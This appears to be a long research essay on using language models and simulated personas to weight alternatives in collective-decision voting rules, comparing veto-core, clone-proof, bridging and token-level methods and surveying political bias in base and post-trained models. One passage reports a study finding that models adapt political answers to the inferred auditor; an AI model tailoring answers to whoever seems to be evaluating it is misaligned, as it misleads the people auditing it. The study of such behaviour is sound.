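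Chooi and colleagues also had the model write a new compromise after reading the 20 statements. On abortion, these compromises averaged 0.0055, or 0.0030 if the model also saw how the 20 voters ranked the statements. The compromises had no mass in D, so an alternative can score well without any mass of its own.

The rules came out in the same order on real rankings, including those of participants in the Habermas machine study, so the comparison between rules is less likely to be an artefact of simulated voters. This does not show that the personas provide a fair D, since every score depends on D. In the 60/40 electorate, alternative a scores a perfect 0 when D consists of favourites and 0.30 when it consists mostly of compromises. If all 815 personas belonged to one party, veto by consumption could still score close to 0.

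### Strategic proposals

Real voters who write their own statements can do so strategically. A coalition that wants to block a statement can use the mass of any statement its members prefer to it, even mass that their opponents supplied. A member of the majority who proposes the compromise c therefore helps the minority block a. In the example where a, b and c have masses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, a becomes the only winner if slightly more than half of the majority switch from proposing c to proposing a. The minority has no good reply, because proposing b instead of c does not reduce the mass of a.

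Exaggerating utilities is even more effective. If everyone honestly gives 0.6 to their favourite and 0.4 to c, the compromise wins. But if just over a sixth of the majority, or 10% of all voters, claim to value only a, then a wins.

According to *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, Moulin and Peleg showed that variants of these elimination procedures can elect the same winner whether people vote honestly or strategically. Those results concern the voting stage, when people strike out alternatives, so they do not remove the incentive to propose extreme alternatives.

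The organisers could instead ask a separate random sample of people, who have no vote, to write the statements. These people would still care about the outcome and could write strategically. Personas avoid this problem as long as the voters do not write their own descriptions, but the quality of the distribution then depends on how well the personas simulate the voters.

### How well simulated people match real ones

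Castricato and colleagues checked their personas by asking 80 people to imitate 20 of them and comparing the answers with those of language models. GPT-4's answers agreed substantially with those of the human imitators. This shows only that the model plays a given role much as other people would, because nobody compared the answers with those of real people who fit the personas, such as a nurse from Missouri.

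The difference matters for minorities. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, collected free-text answers from 3,200 people and compared them with answers from four models instructed to take on one of 16 identities. For several groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than like what its members wrote. GPT-4, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than people's. The models are old now, but the study is especially relevant because it examined written opinions, which is what D would consist of.

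Giving a model more information about each person may add little to its accuracy. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave models people's answers to more than 500 questions and had them predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and those of their simulated twin was 0.20, and it was lower on political questions. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full profiles, 0.746 with demographic details alone and 0.629 for random answers. The models were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

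A defender of the persona method could reply that D doesn't need to match individuals, because its probabilities stay the same if the model swaps two people's views. This is a good answer to the low correlation, but it doesn't cover errors that affect everyone in the same direction. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 94% of the 164 outcomes. The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking only ten people.

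Newer models still have this problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared personas with respondents to three US surveys. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in the respondents'. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among personas as among respondents. The most recent model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme, with less than half of the respondents' variation within each party.

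This could change the result of a vote. Suppose that 60% of a town supports a party that favours a new road, but only 70% of those supporters want the road, along with 10% of everyone else, so 46% of residents want it overall. If the residents wrote the statements, the road would have a mass of 0.46 and lose, because its votes and mass would add up to 0.92, which is less than 1. Personas who all follow the party line would give it a mass of 0.60, raising the sum to 1.06, and the road would win although 54% of residents oppose it.

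Personas can be politically skewed before they answer any questions. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million US personas, some with the template method of Castricato and colleagues. The more details a model filled in, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until every state voted Democratic in a simulation of the 2024 presidential election. Personas that contained only census data came closest to the real result. In the dataset that Chooi and colleagues used, a keyword search labelled 431 of the 815 adults progressive and 255 conservative. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) compared simulated votes with the members' actual votes and found a centre-left bias, even though the personas described real politicians.

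A model given a persona may not match people's answers any better than a model without one. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Detailed personas did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse, with the largest distortions on a few questions and among underrepresented groups.

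### Correcting the simulation

A higher temperature, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes are the simplest ways to add variety, but Bang and colleagues found that they mostly made each persona answer more randomly. With one model, personas asked the same question twice were only 33% to 59% as consistent as a person. That inconsistency might be tolerable in a persona that writes one statement for D, but not in one that has to rank statements as a voter.

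Their own method gives each persona a level of political engagement, a set of values and lasting disagreements with its party on particular issues. It then adjusts the answers to match survey totals for each party. At a human level of consistency, this brought the pattern of opinions closer to the human one than any alternative they tried, but the error was still larger than the difference between two samples of real people.

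Other corrections also rely on human data. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) selects personas so that their psychological test results match those of a population. With one model, this cut the error by about half compared with an existing set of personas. *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws many answers from a model and trains a second system to predict human answers from them. This reduced the error for a population's average answer by up to 58%. For individuals, the error fell by 71% on school test questions but by only 27% on a set of opinion surveys.

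If the organisers have a good survey on the issue itself, they could set the mass of each position from the survey and use the model only to write the statements. Simulation is more useful when they have answers from some voters and need to estimate the rest. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that when fewer than 30% of participants had given their preferences, the sample combined with a model's predictions estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone.

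### Which characteristics, and from which population

Even if the simulation is accurate, the organisers have to decide what to put in each persona. If the description includes a party, the model may write the party's position, and if it includes a religion or an occupation, the model may write about that. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods have no principled way to choose these attributes or their values, and proposes taking both from published social science on the topic. The organisers can then cite research to support their choices, although they still have to decide which studies to use.

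Most researchers say little about the population either. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", while only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) adds that if the answers within each group are wrong, the results are biased even with a perfect mix of ages, sexes and regions.

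For a vote, the choice of population is political. Chooi and colleagues removed everyone under 18, which is normal for an electorate. But suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16, and 49.5% of adults are in favour. If only adults supply D, the proposal narrowly loses. Now suppose 16- and 17-year-olds also contribute to D, and that they make up 3% of the enlarged population and all favour the change. The proposal's mass rises to 0.51 and it wins, although no one under 18 has voted. The same issue arises for non-citizen residents in a vote on immigration. They appear in census data, so a method that draws personas from the census includes them unless someone excludes them.

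## Voting rules that use no reference distribution

Since people can object to every reference distribution D proposed so far, organisers might do better with a voting rule that doesn't need one. Most familiar rules use only a list of alternatives and the voters' rankings, so nobody has to decide how much each alternative should count.

### Clone-proofness

Near-copies are a worry when a language model writes the list. Under equal weights, as shown earlier, an alternative that 45% of voters prefer can win if the list contains it twice. A clone-proof rule prevents this because deleting one of a set of clones never changes the result, except that another clone wins if the deleted one was winning. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Tideman and notes that only a few single-winner rules are clone-proof. The Habermas machine's rule is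 one of them, as Schulze (2018) proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting*.

The Schulze rule uses only head-to-head comparisons. No voter ranks anything between two clones, so both have the same results against every other alternative. If a chain of pairwise victories passes through several clones, a chain that uses only one of them is just as strong, so adding clones does not change the outcome. For example, if 55% of voters prefer a to b and the list contains ten versions of b, then a beats each version by 55 to 45 and wins.

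Clones are common in practice. Delemazure examined 2,581 sets of ballots from the Habermas machine study. Each set contained five people's rankings of four statements. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these sets, compared with 17.3% of sets of random rankings. Under plurality and Borda, which are not clone-proof, about 9% of the pairs of clones failed the clone-proofness test.

### The insult and the majority

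Chooi and colleagues object that clone-proofness can hurt minorities. Their example is a model that insults a minority 1% of the time. Suppose the ballot contains 99 neutral summaries and one insult, all voters regard the summaries as interchangeable, and 51% prefer the insult. A clone-proof rule must give the same result as if there were only one summary, so the insult wins by 51 to 49.

In the veto core, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult because its mass is 0.01, so the other 49% can block it. The 51% cannot block a summary, because the insult is the only statement they prefer to it.

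Other clone-proof rules share the Schulze rule's problem here if they treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and never count extra support against an alternative. Clone-proofness reduces the choice to two alternatives, and such a rule must then follow the majority. To protect the minority, a rule needs a reason to give the insult less weight than the summaries, and D provides one.

A defender of the Schulze rule can answer with a different example. Suppose the model writes 99 interchangeable arguments for keeping the voting age at 18 and one for lowering it to 16, and 51% of voters prefer the argument for lowering it. The rankings have the same form as before, so the veto core again lets the 49% block the majority's choice. This time the majority has a good complaint, since its choice loses only because the model rarely writes what the majority wants. Each rule treats the two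 cases the same way, so choosing between the rules means deciding whether to trust the model's frequencies or a bare majority.

### Near-copies that are not exact clones

Clone-proofness is also weaker than it seems, because it covers only exact clones. Chooi and colleagues call it brittle for this reason and cite an election from *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (Pierczyński and Szufa, 2024). In that election, Alice and Adam belong to one party and Bob to another.

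| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 46% | Adam, Alice, Bob |
| 5% | Alice, Bob, Adam |
| 43% | Bob, Alice, Adam |
| 6% | Bob, Adam, Alice |

Ninety-five percent of voters rank Alice and Adam next to each other. Alice beats Bob by 51 to 49, Bob beats Adam by 54 to 46, and Adam beats Alice by 52 to 48. With three candidates in a cycle, the Schulze rule in effect ignores the narrowest victory, Alice's over Bob, so Bob wins. If Adam had not run, Alice would have won. The veto core with equal weights elects Alice whether or not Adam runs, but near-copies like Adam can change its result in other elections.

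Delemazure proves that the problem gets worse with four or more alternatives. In one of his constructions, all but 13 of 2,026 voters rank a and b next to each other. Under the Schulze rule, a wins. If we delete b, c wins, and if we delete a, d wins. In larger electorates, the share of voters who separate a and b can be as small as we like.

Results on real ballots are more favorable. In the Habermas machine data, Delemazure looked at pairs of statements that four of the five voters ranked next to each other. He tested Ranked Pairs, a clone-proof rule that he expects to behave much like Schulze. For 83% of the pairs, deleting either statement left the result essentially unchanged, compared with 71% under Borda and 73% under plurality. For 96% of the pairs, at least one of the two statements could be deleted without any effect. So clone-proof rules help with near-copies, but the choice of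 statements still matters.

Pierczyński and Szufa propose a fix in which the organisers declare which candidates are allies, and the rule ensures that no candidate's presence makes an ally lose the election. That works for parties, which publish lists of their candidates. If the alternatives are statements, someone would have to decide which ones express the same position, as they would if versions of a position shared a single weight.

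### Which statements reach the vote

Under the Schulze rule, a model's probability of writing a statement doesn't affect the share of votes the statement needs to win, but it still determines the statement's chance of being considered if the ballot is sampled from the model. Tessler and colleagues' Habermas machine uses this rule in four simulated elections, each over 16 statements sampled from a model. A statement with a probability of 0.01 has a 47% chance of appearing in at least one election. If that statement is an insult that a majority of the group prefers, and the machine predicts this preference correctly, the insult wins about 47% of the time.

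More sampling reduces this dependence. With 500 draws in total, the same statement would appear more than 99% of the time. As the number of draws grows, the result depends less on how often the model writes a statement and more on whether it can write it at all. This is an advantage over the veto core, where D keeps its full influence however many statements the organisers draw. But a statement with a probability of one in a million would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of appearing, and sampling settings that discard unlikely words can reduce a position's probability to zero.

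### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes selecting a slate of statements that together represent the participants, instead of a single text. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. A group of at least 20 has a valid complaint if some possible statement would give every member at least a certain level of utility, while each member's assigned statement gives them less than that level. The slate is acceptable if people can be matched to statements, in equal groups, in a way that leaves no valid complaint.

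The guarantee needs no D because a group's claim depends on its size. In the 60/40 electorate from earlier sections, the slate could contain three statements for a and two for b, but neither side has to accept anything the other wants. If we shrink the slate to one statement, a complaint has to come from everyone at once, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. In that electorate, the majority's favourite, the minority's favourite and the compromise all satisfy it.

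In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues produced five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents and showed them to a new sample of 100. Of the new sample, 84% said that the statement they were matched with captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is good evidence that the method can describe a range of opinion, which is a different task from finding a statement the whole group would endorse.

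The method also relies much more on the language model. The algorithm for the veto core needs only random draws, but here the model has to find the best of all possible statements for a given group. Blair and Larson, whose own method is described below, object that nobody can see which trade-offs the model makes in doing this, so it gains a new kind of control over the agenda.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) analyses the case where the model's answers are imperfect. If the model's statement always attracts at least a share γ of the supporters that the best possible statement would attract, the guarantee still holds for groups 1/γ times as large. At γ = 0.5, a group would need 40 people instead of 20 to be sure of a statement. The share γ has to hold for every group, so if the model writes well for most people but badly for one minority,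 the minority's figure sets the guarantee for everyone. Measuring γ is also hard, because it requires knowing the best possible statement, which the model may have missed. The choice of model therefore still matters, but it affects the quality of the search, not the weight of each statement.

### Approval across groups

Bridging-based ranking selects single statements that people on different sides approve of. Chooi and colleagues describe its use on Polis and Remesh, where participants submit statements and rate each other's. Both platforms favour statements with high approval in every cluster of users. A similar method selects among the notes that users write to correct social media posts or add context to them. Chooi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slaughter and co-authors, which found that such notes reduce the spread of misinformation.

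Approval rates don't depend on how many other statements are on the list, so this method needs no D to score a statement. But the scores do depend on how people are divided into groups. Suppose a statement's score is its lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose also that a town consists of four equal parts: young and old people in the centre, and young and old people in the outskirts. Everyone in the centre approves of statement X and nobody else does. All the young people approve of statement Y and none of the old people do. Each statement therefore has the approval of half the town. If the groups are centre and outskirts, X scores 0 and Y scores 50%. If the groups are young and old, the scores are reversed.

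Software can find the groups by comparing how people voted, so no organiser has to name them. But then the result again depends on which statements are on the list. If eight of ten statements are about the centre and the outskirts, the votes will mostly separate people by where they live, and Y will come out ahead. A campaign that submitted many such statements could change the groups, even though it could not directly change any statement's approval rate.

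With this score, a group's power to block a statement depends less on its size than on whether the software identifies it as a cluster. A group of 5% that forms its own cluster can defeat a statement that everyone else approves of, but a group of 20% spread over several clusters cannot. In the insult example, the minority is safe if it forms its own cluster, but may not be otherwise. Chooi and colleagues argue that the veto core is more general because it gives guarantees to every group of voters, including those that nobody identified in advance.

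### Vetoes based on disapproval

A more direct way to protect voters seems to be asking them which alternatives they find unacceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), each voter ranks the alternatives and also says which ones are acceptable. These answers are used to decide which alternatives a society should permit, so any number can be permitted, and someone else makes the final choice.

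Dong and colleagues' simplest rule accepts every alternative approved by at least a fixed share of voters, such as 60%. It needs no measure over the alternatives, because it judges each one separately. They prove that threshold rules are the only rules that judge alternatives separately and meet a few basic requirements, such as treating all voters alike. The drawback is that the result depends only on how many voters object, not on who they are. To let a united 10% exclude what it finds intolerable, the threshold would have to be above 90%. Any 10% of voters with mild and unrelated objections could then exclude an alternative too, and on a divisive issue nothing might pass.

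To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues propose the Disapproval Veto Core. A coalition blocks an alternative if the coalition meets Moulin's condition and none of its members approves of the alternative. They added the second condition because the ordinary veto core can exclude every alternative that anyone approves of. In one of their examples, nearly all voters approve of nearly all the alternatives, but the core contains a single alternative, which nobody approves of.

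This rule still needs a measure. Dong and colleagues count alternatives when the list is finite and use volume when the alternatives fill a flat-sided solid, as in *Policy Aggregation*. D is uniform in both cases, so splitting an alternative into several versions can still change the outcome, though less easily. Suppose that 55% of voters prefer a to b, 30% prefer b and find a unacceptable, and 15% prefer b but could accept a. In the ordinary core, listing b twice is enough to block a. In the Disapproval Veto Core, only the 30% can object, and they need alternatives with a total mass above 0.70. That takes three versions of b, which have a mass of 0.75, because two have only 0.67.

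It would be hard to keep the protection of proportional veto power without a measure over the alternatives. Dong and colleagues define a coalition's veto power as the measure of the alternatives it can exclude, so proportional veto power has no meaning if the measure is removed. Counting the alternatives or measuring their volume doesn't work when the supply of texts is endless, so the organisers would have to draw a sample from a model and count the statements in it. The model's sampling distribution would then be the measure.

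### Building a text token by token

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) build a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of holding a vote on finished statements. They define a participant's utility for a text as the probability that a language model given that participant's written opinion would write it. They then search for the text that maximizes the lowest utility among the participants.

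In their illustration, one participant wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power. "We should go nuclear" has a utility of 0.20 for the first participant and 0.60 for the second. A sentence that recommends investing in clean energy with a diverse portfolio wins because its utilities are higher for both, at 0.56 and 0.63.

The candidate tokens come from a separate reference model. At each step, the search considers only a few of this model's most likely tokens, and in one experiment only two. If the reference model had supplied only "go nuclear" and "wait and see", which has a utility of 0.10 for both participants, the nuclear sentence would have won. The reference model's probabilities determine which texts the search can reach, but not how much each one counts. This is less influence than D has in the veto core, but two tokens per step is a severe restriction.

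Blair and Larson also prove a guarantee for a version that chooses a lottery over texts. A group with 30% of the participants, for example, could not take 30% of the probability and move it to other texts in a way that makes some members better off and none worse off. The guarantee covers only the texts that the search considers. They prove that restricting the search further to make it faster can cause an unlimited loss, because it may remove exactly the texts that everyone values most. They compare this to an election, which we judge by the candidates who ran and not by everyone who could have run. The comparison is only partly fair, because human candidates decide for themselves whether to run, while the search determines which texts are considered.

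Language models also influence the result through the utilities. Suppose a participant likes two positions equally, and the model representing them gives each position a probability of 0.5. If the first position has one standard wording and the second has ten equally likely wordings, the first position's wording has a utility of 0.5 and each of the second's has a utility of only 0.05. The method therefore favours positions that have a standard wording. Blair and Larson compared a similar probability score with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found that the correlation was positive but "still somewhat low".

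Blair and Larson's main test used three questions from the Habermas machine study. They measured how surprising each statement was to the model standing in for the worst-off participant, where lower scores are better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, compared with 15.69 for the original Habermas machine. But the same small model proposed the tokens, stood in for the participants and calculated the scores, while the Habermas machine's statements came from a different model. They acknowledge that this may explain the Habermas machine's poor result. They recommend using the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions, until people understand the method better.

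## Political bias in base and post-trained models

The statements someone draws from a language model depend on which positions the model tends to write. If the model also supplies the reference distribution D, that tendency determines how many votes each position needs. Chooi and colleagues lean towards base models for this purpose partly because they seem more moderate. The only evidence they cite is a 2024 study of political quizzes, which does not settle whether base models are more moderate.

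### Quiz scores from 2024

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and repeated each test ten times. Many of the tests are internet quizzes, such as the Political Compass, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. Most of the tests placed the chat models left of centre. The main exception, the Nolan Test, classified most of the models as centrist. Rozado then gave the same tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which scored very close to the centre.

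However, the base models' scores were almost the same as those Rozado got by picking answers at random. Base models often do not answer the question, and on average 42% of their replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models. Rozado used another model to match each reply to one of the permitted answers. In a sample of replies from base models, its choices agreed with Rozado's own in only 56% of cases, compared with 93% for chat models.

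Random answers score near the centre because left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. A base model that wrote only nonsense could therefore look moderate. Rozado calls the base-model result "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive" and thinks the central scores came from a mixture of left-wing and right-wing views, not from consistently moderate ones. An organiser who chose a base model because of this study would not know whether it writes moderate statements, partisan statements from both sides or incoherent ones.

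In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, as Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes. They compared how often each model gave each answer with how often the US public and 60 demographic groups did. This is closer to what organisers need to know about D than a single left-right score, although the models still chose from a list. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) cites the study as evidence that post-training on human preferences tends to give models stronger political views. Rozado's results for chat models fit this, but a base model with weaker views may still be one-sided.

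### Two versions of the same model

Later studies compared base models with their post-trained versions. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, four of them base models, on 89 political statements. It used three wordings of each statement and ten prompts, nine of which let the model reply in free text. A classifier labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the base models scored around 0, and the post-trained versions scored further left. No model was clearly on the right.

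The base models' scores depended heavily on the prompt. One Llama base model scored moderately left when asked to "give your opinion on the provided statement" and far right when asked to "please respond to the provided statement". If D were this sensitive, organisers could reverse its political lean by rewording an instruction that doesn't seem political.

A score near 0 is ambiguous in this study too. Faulborn and colleagues included a politically reversed version of every statement, so a model that agreed with everything would score 0. They also discarded about a third of the replies because the classifier's confidence in them was too low.

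In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and placed the models and voters on one scale. In the 2022 survey, the average strong Democrat scored −3.06. Two of the base models were within about a point of the voters who identified with neither party, while the third, Llama 3.1 70B, scored −1.73. All three post-trained versions scored around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats. Post-training moved the models left by 1.0 to 3.4 points.

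These base models mostly gave consistent answers rather than random ones. Aldahoul and colleagues asked each question with the two answers in both orders, and each model's most common answer was the same in more than 85% of cases. They excluded a fourth base model because it always chose whichever answer came first. The other three gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers overall, but they took a side on many individual questions.

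The study doesn't show how consistently the models took their positions, because Aldahoul and colleagues kept only the most common one-word reply to each question. A model that supports a policy in 51% of its replies looks the same as one that supports it in 99%. If those percentages were the masses of two alternatives in D, the policy's opponents would need more than 51% of the votes in the first case and more than 99% in the second.

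Rozado later ran a test closer to how organisers would use a model. *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* reports that chat models asked to write policy recommendations for the European Union made left-leaning proposals more than 80% of the time. Base models' proposals were closer to the centre but still mildly left-leaning, and were again often incoherent.

On average, base models therefore seem to lean less to the left than their post-trained versions. This does not show that base models are moderate, and most of the evidence comes from models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

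### Where the lean comes from

The lean might come from the original training text, from post-training or from both. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for it in the public training data of three model families. Two language models classified sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table gives the results for four of the six datasets.

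| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | original training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | original training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| SFT mix | post-training of OLMo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | post-training of OLMo 3 on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

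Post-training data contained less political content than pre-training data, but that content leaned further left. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in both validation tests, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Suppose D came from a model that wrote left-wing and right-wing statements on some topic in the same proportions as its political training documents. With the proportions in Dolma 3, the right-wing side would have a mass of 0.36 and would need more than 64% of the votes to win. With those in the SFT mix, it would have a mass of 0.14 and would need more than 86%. Real output will not match these proportions exactly, and the proportions will differ between topics. For example, taxation, gun laws and Christianity were prominent topics in right-leaning documents, while minority rights and affordable housing were prominent in left-leaning ones.

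Ceron and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, using 72 versions of each statement and 30 replies to each version. Across eight policy issues, the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions, though less consistently. For example, it tended to favour a larger welfare state and oppose restrictive migration policy. The positions in the models' replies correlated strongly with those in the training documents, at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation rose only slightly, from 0.91 for the base model to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training.

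Each of these correlations rests on only eight policy issues, and Ceron and colleagues point out that they don't prove the documents caused the replies. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views on US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. But the researchers had little data to compare, because one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

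Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training either introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it, and the results of Ceron and colleagues fit amplification better. Rozado suggested in 2024 that a model might instead learn a lean from its original training text but show it only once post-training has taught it to answer coherently. Post-training could then reveal a lean without adding one. Either way, organisers who choose a base model should expect a weaker lean, but they cannot assume there is none.

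Post-training can also move a model in whichever political direction the developer chooses. Rozado trained a version of GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 short texts from conservative magazines and authors, and from a model told to write like them. This version scored on the right in all four of the main tests, and a left-wing version made in the same way scored on the left. Chooi and colleagues' other candidate for D is a model fine-tuned for the purpose, and whoever chose its training examples could shift its politics in the same way.

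### Tests of written answers

A reference distribution consists of statements that a model writes, so the model's answers to political questionnaires are only indirect evidence about the distribution. Those answers may also not measure a stable lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that models partly adapt their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. If so, some of the left-wing lean found with the usual questionnaires is a response to the presumed researcher, and a prompt that seemed to come from a town council might get different answers.

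In the largest test of free-text answers, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous responses from 24 models on 30 political topics, making about 180,000 judgments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Readers rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. An account from Stanford's business school adds that readers saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The pattern was less uniform on the other 12, so the problem for organisers depends on their topic.

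Readers can see an accurate answer as slanted, so these ratings don't prove the answers were unfair. They still matter for D, because the voters who have to accept the distribution would judge it in much the same way. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that readers saw, particularly among Republicans. Organisers could add such an instruction to their prompt, but it might replace one-sided statements with overviews of both sides, which would help a compromise win.

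The laboratories now run their own tests, also on free text. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles, and had GPT-5 grade the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. The answers showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones, most of all on charged liberal ones. The wording of the topic could therefore affect D too. For example, "Should 16-year-olds vote?" may produce different statements from "Why do we deny young people a voice?"

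OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is of little use to organisers, because most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics, while every statement in D would be political.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model paired requests for the same task from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grader model checks whether the two responses are equally helpful and detailed. Over 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In a later update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

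Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses in the 2025 comparison, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models differed most over Llama 4's responses. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response, though polite and neutral, didn't do what the prompt asked.

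A model can score high on this test and still have a very lopsided D. The test prompts specify which side to argue for, while a prompt for D would usually give only the topic. For example, a model could write equally good essays for and against lowering the voting age, but favour lowering it in 95 of 100 statements when the prompt doesn't specify a side.

Anthropic also trains Claude to answer so that readers cannot identify it as liberal or conservative, and to present several perspectives where people reasonably disagree. This is sensible for an assistant, but it pushes D towards the balanced overviews described earlier.

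### Average lean and mass

Nearly all of these studies report an average, such as a position on a left-right scale. The veto core's guarantees depend on the mass of particular sets of statements, which cannot be determined from an average.

Suppose we place statements on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and a model writes a statement at 2 80% of the time and one at −8 the other 20%. Its average is 0. The model gives statements at −5 or below a total probability of 0.20, so voters who accept only those statements can force the winner to be one of them if they make up more than 80% of the electorate. Although the model is centrist on average, it gives statements at 5 or above no probability, so voters who accept only those statements could not get an acceptable winner even if they were the whole electorate.

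Averaging over topics hides even more, because a model that writes left-wing statements 90% of the time on immigration and right-wing ones 90% of the time on policing looks balanced overall. But an assembly votes on one topic at a time, and on each of these topics one side would need more than 90% of the votes in a choice between a left-wing and a right-wing statement. Aldahoul and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. Across all 43 models and all issues, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican.

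What counts as the centre also depends on the comparison group. When Aldahoul and colleagues had the models vote on bills from Congress, most fell between the two parties on the main left-right dimension, but on the survey questions every model was on the Democratic side of the scale. Organisers who call a model moderate would have to say whether they mean moderate among politicians, the country's voters or the people in their own assembly.

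Even a D that everyone agrees is moderate is not impartial. Suppose that in the 60/40 electorate a moderate model gives each side's favourite a mass of 0.2 and the compromise 0.6. The compromise wins, and it would keep winning until more than 80% of voters ranked the same favourite first. A moderate D therefore works like a rule that requires a very large majority for anything except the compromise to win. People who think the compromise is wrong in itself, as many on both sides of the abortion debate do, have little reason to accept such a rule.

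Organisers need to know what share of a model's statements each group would accept. They could measure this by drawing statements on their own topic, with their own prompt, and asking people from each group which ones they could accept. With 1,000 draws, they could estimate the mass of each group's acceptable statements to within about three percentage points. The study with human readers comes closest to this, but it measured how slanted answers seemed, not whether each group would accept them.

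### One-sided electorates

Chooi and colleagues showed how a model's lean can affect one group more than another by repeating their experiment with all-conservative and all-progressive electorates of personas. A language model wrote a bridging statement from the topic alone, and they calculated the statement's critical epsilon against the 100 statements in the election. In another version, the model also read descriptions of 20 of the voters. The table gives the mean results, where 0 is best.

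| Topic | Topic alone, conservative voters | Topic alone, progressive voters | With personas, conservative voters | With personas, progressive voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.2775 | 0.0185 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Environment | 0.0843 | 0.0035 | 0.0065 | 0.0018 |
| Policing | 0.0225 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Electoral College | 0.0263 | 0.0280 | 0.0088 | 0.0050 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0220 | 0.0215 | 0.0010 | 0.0143 |
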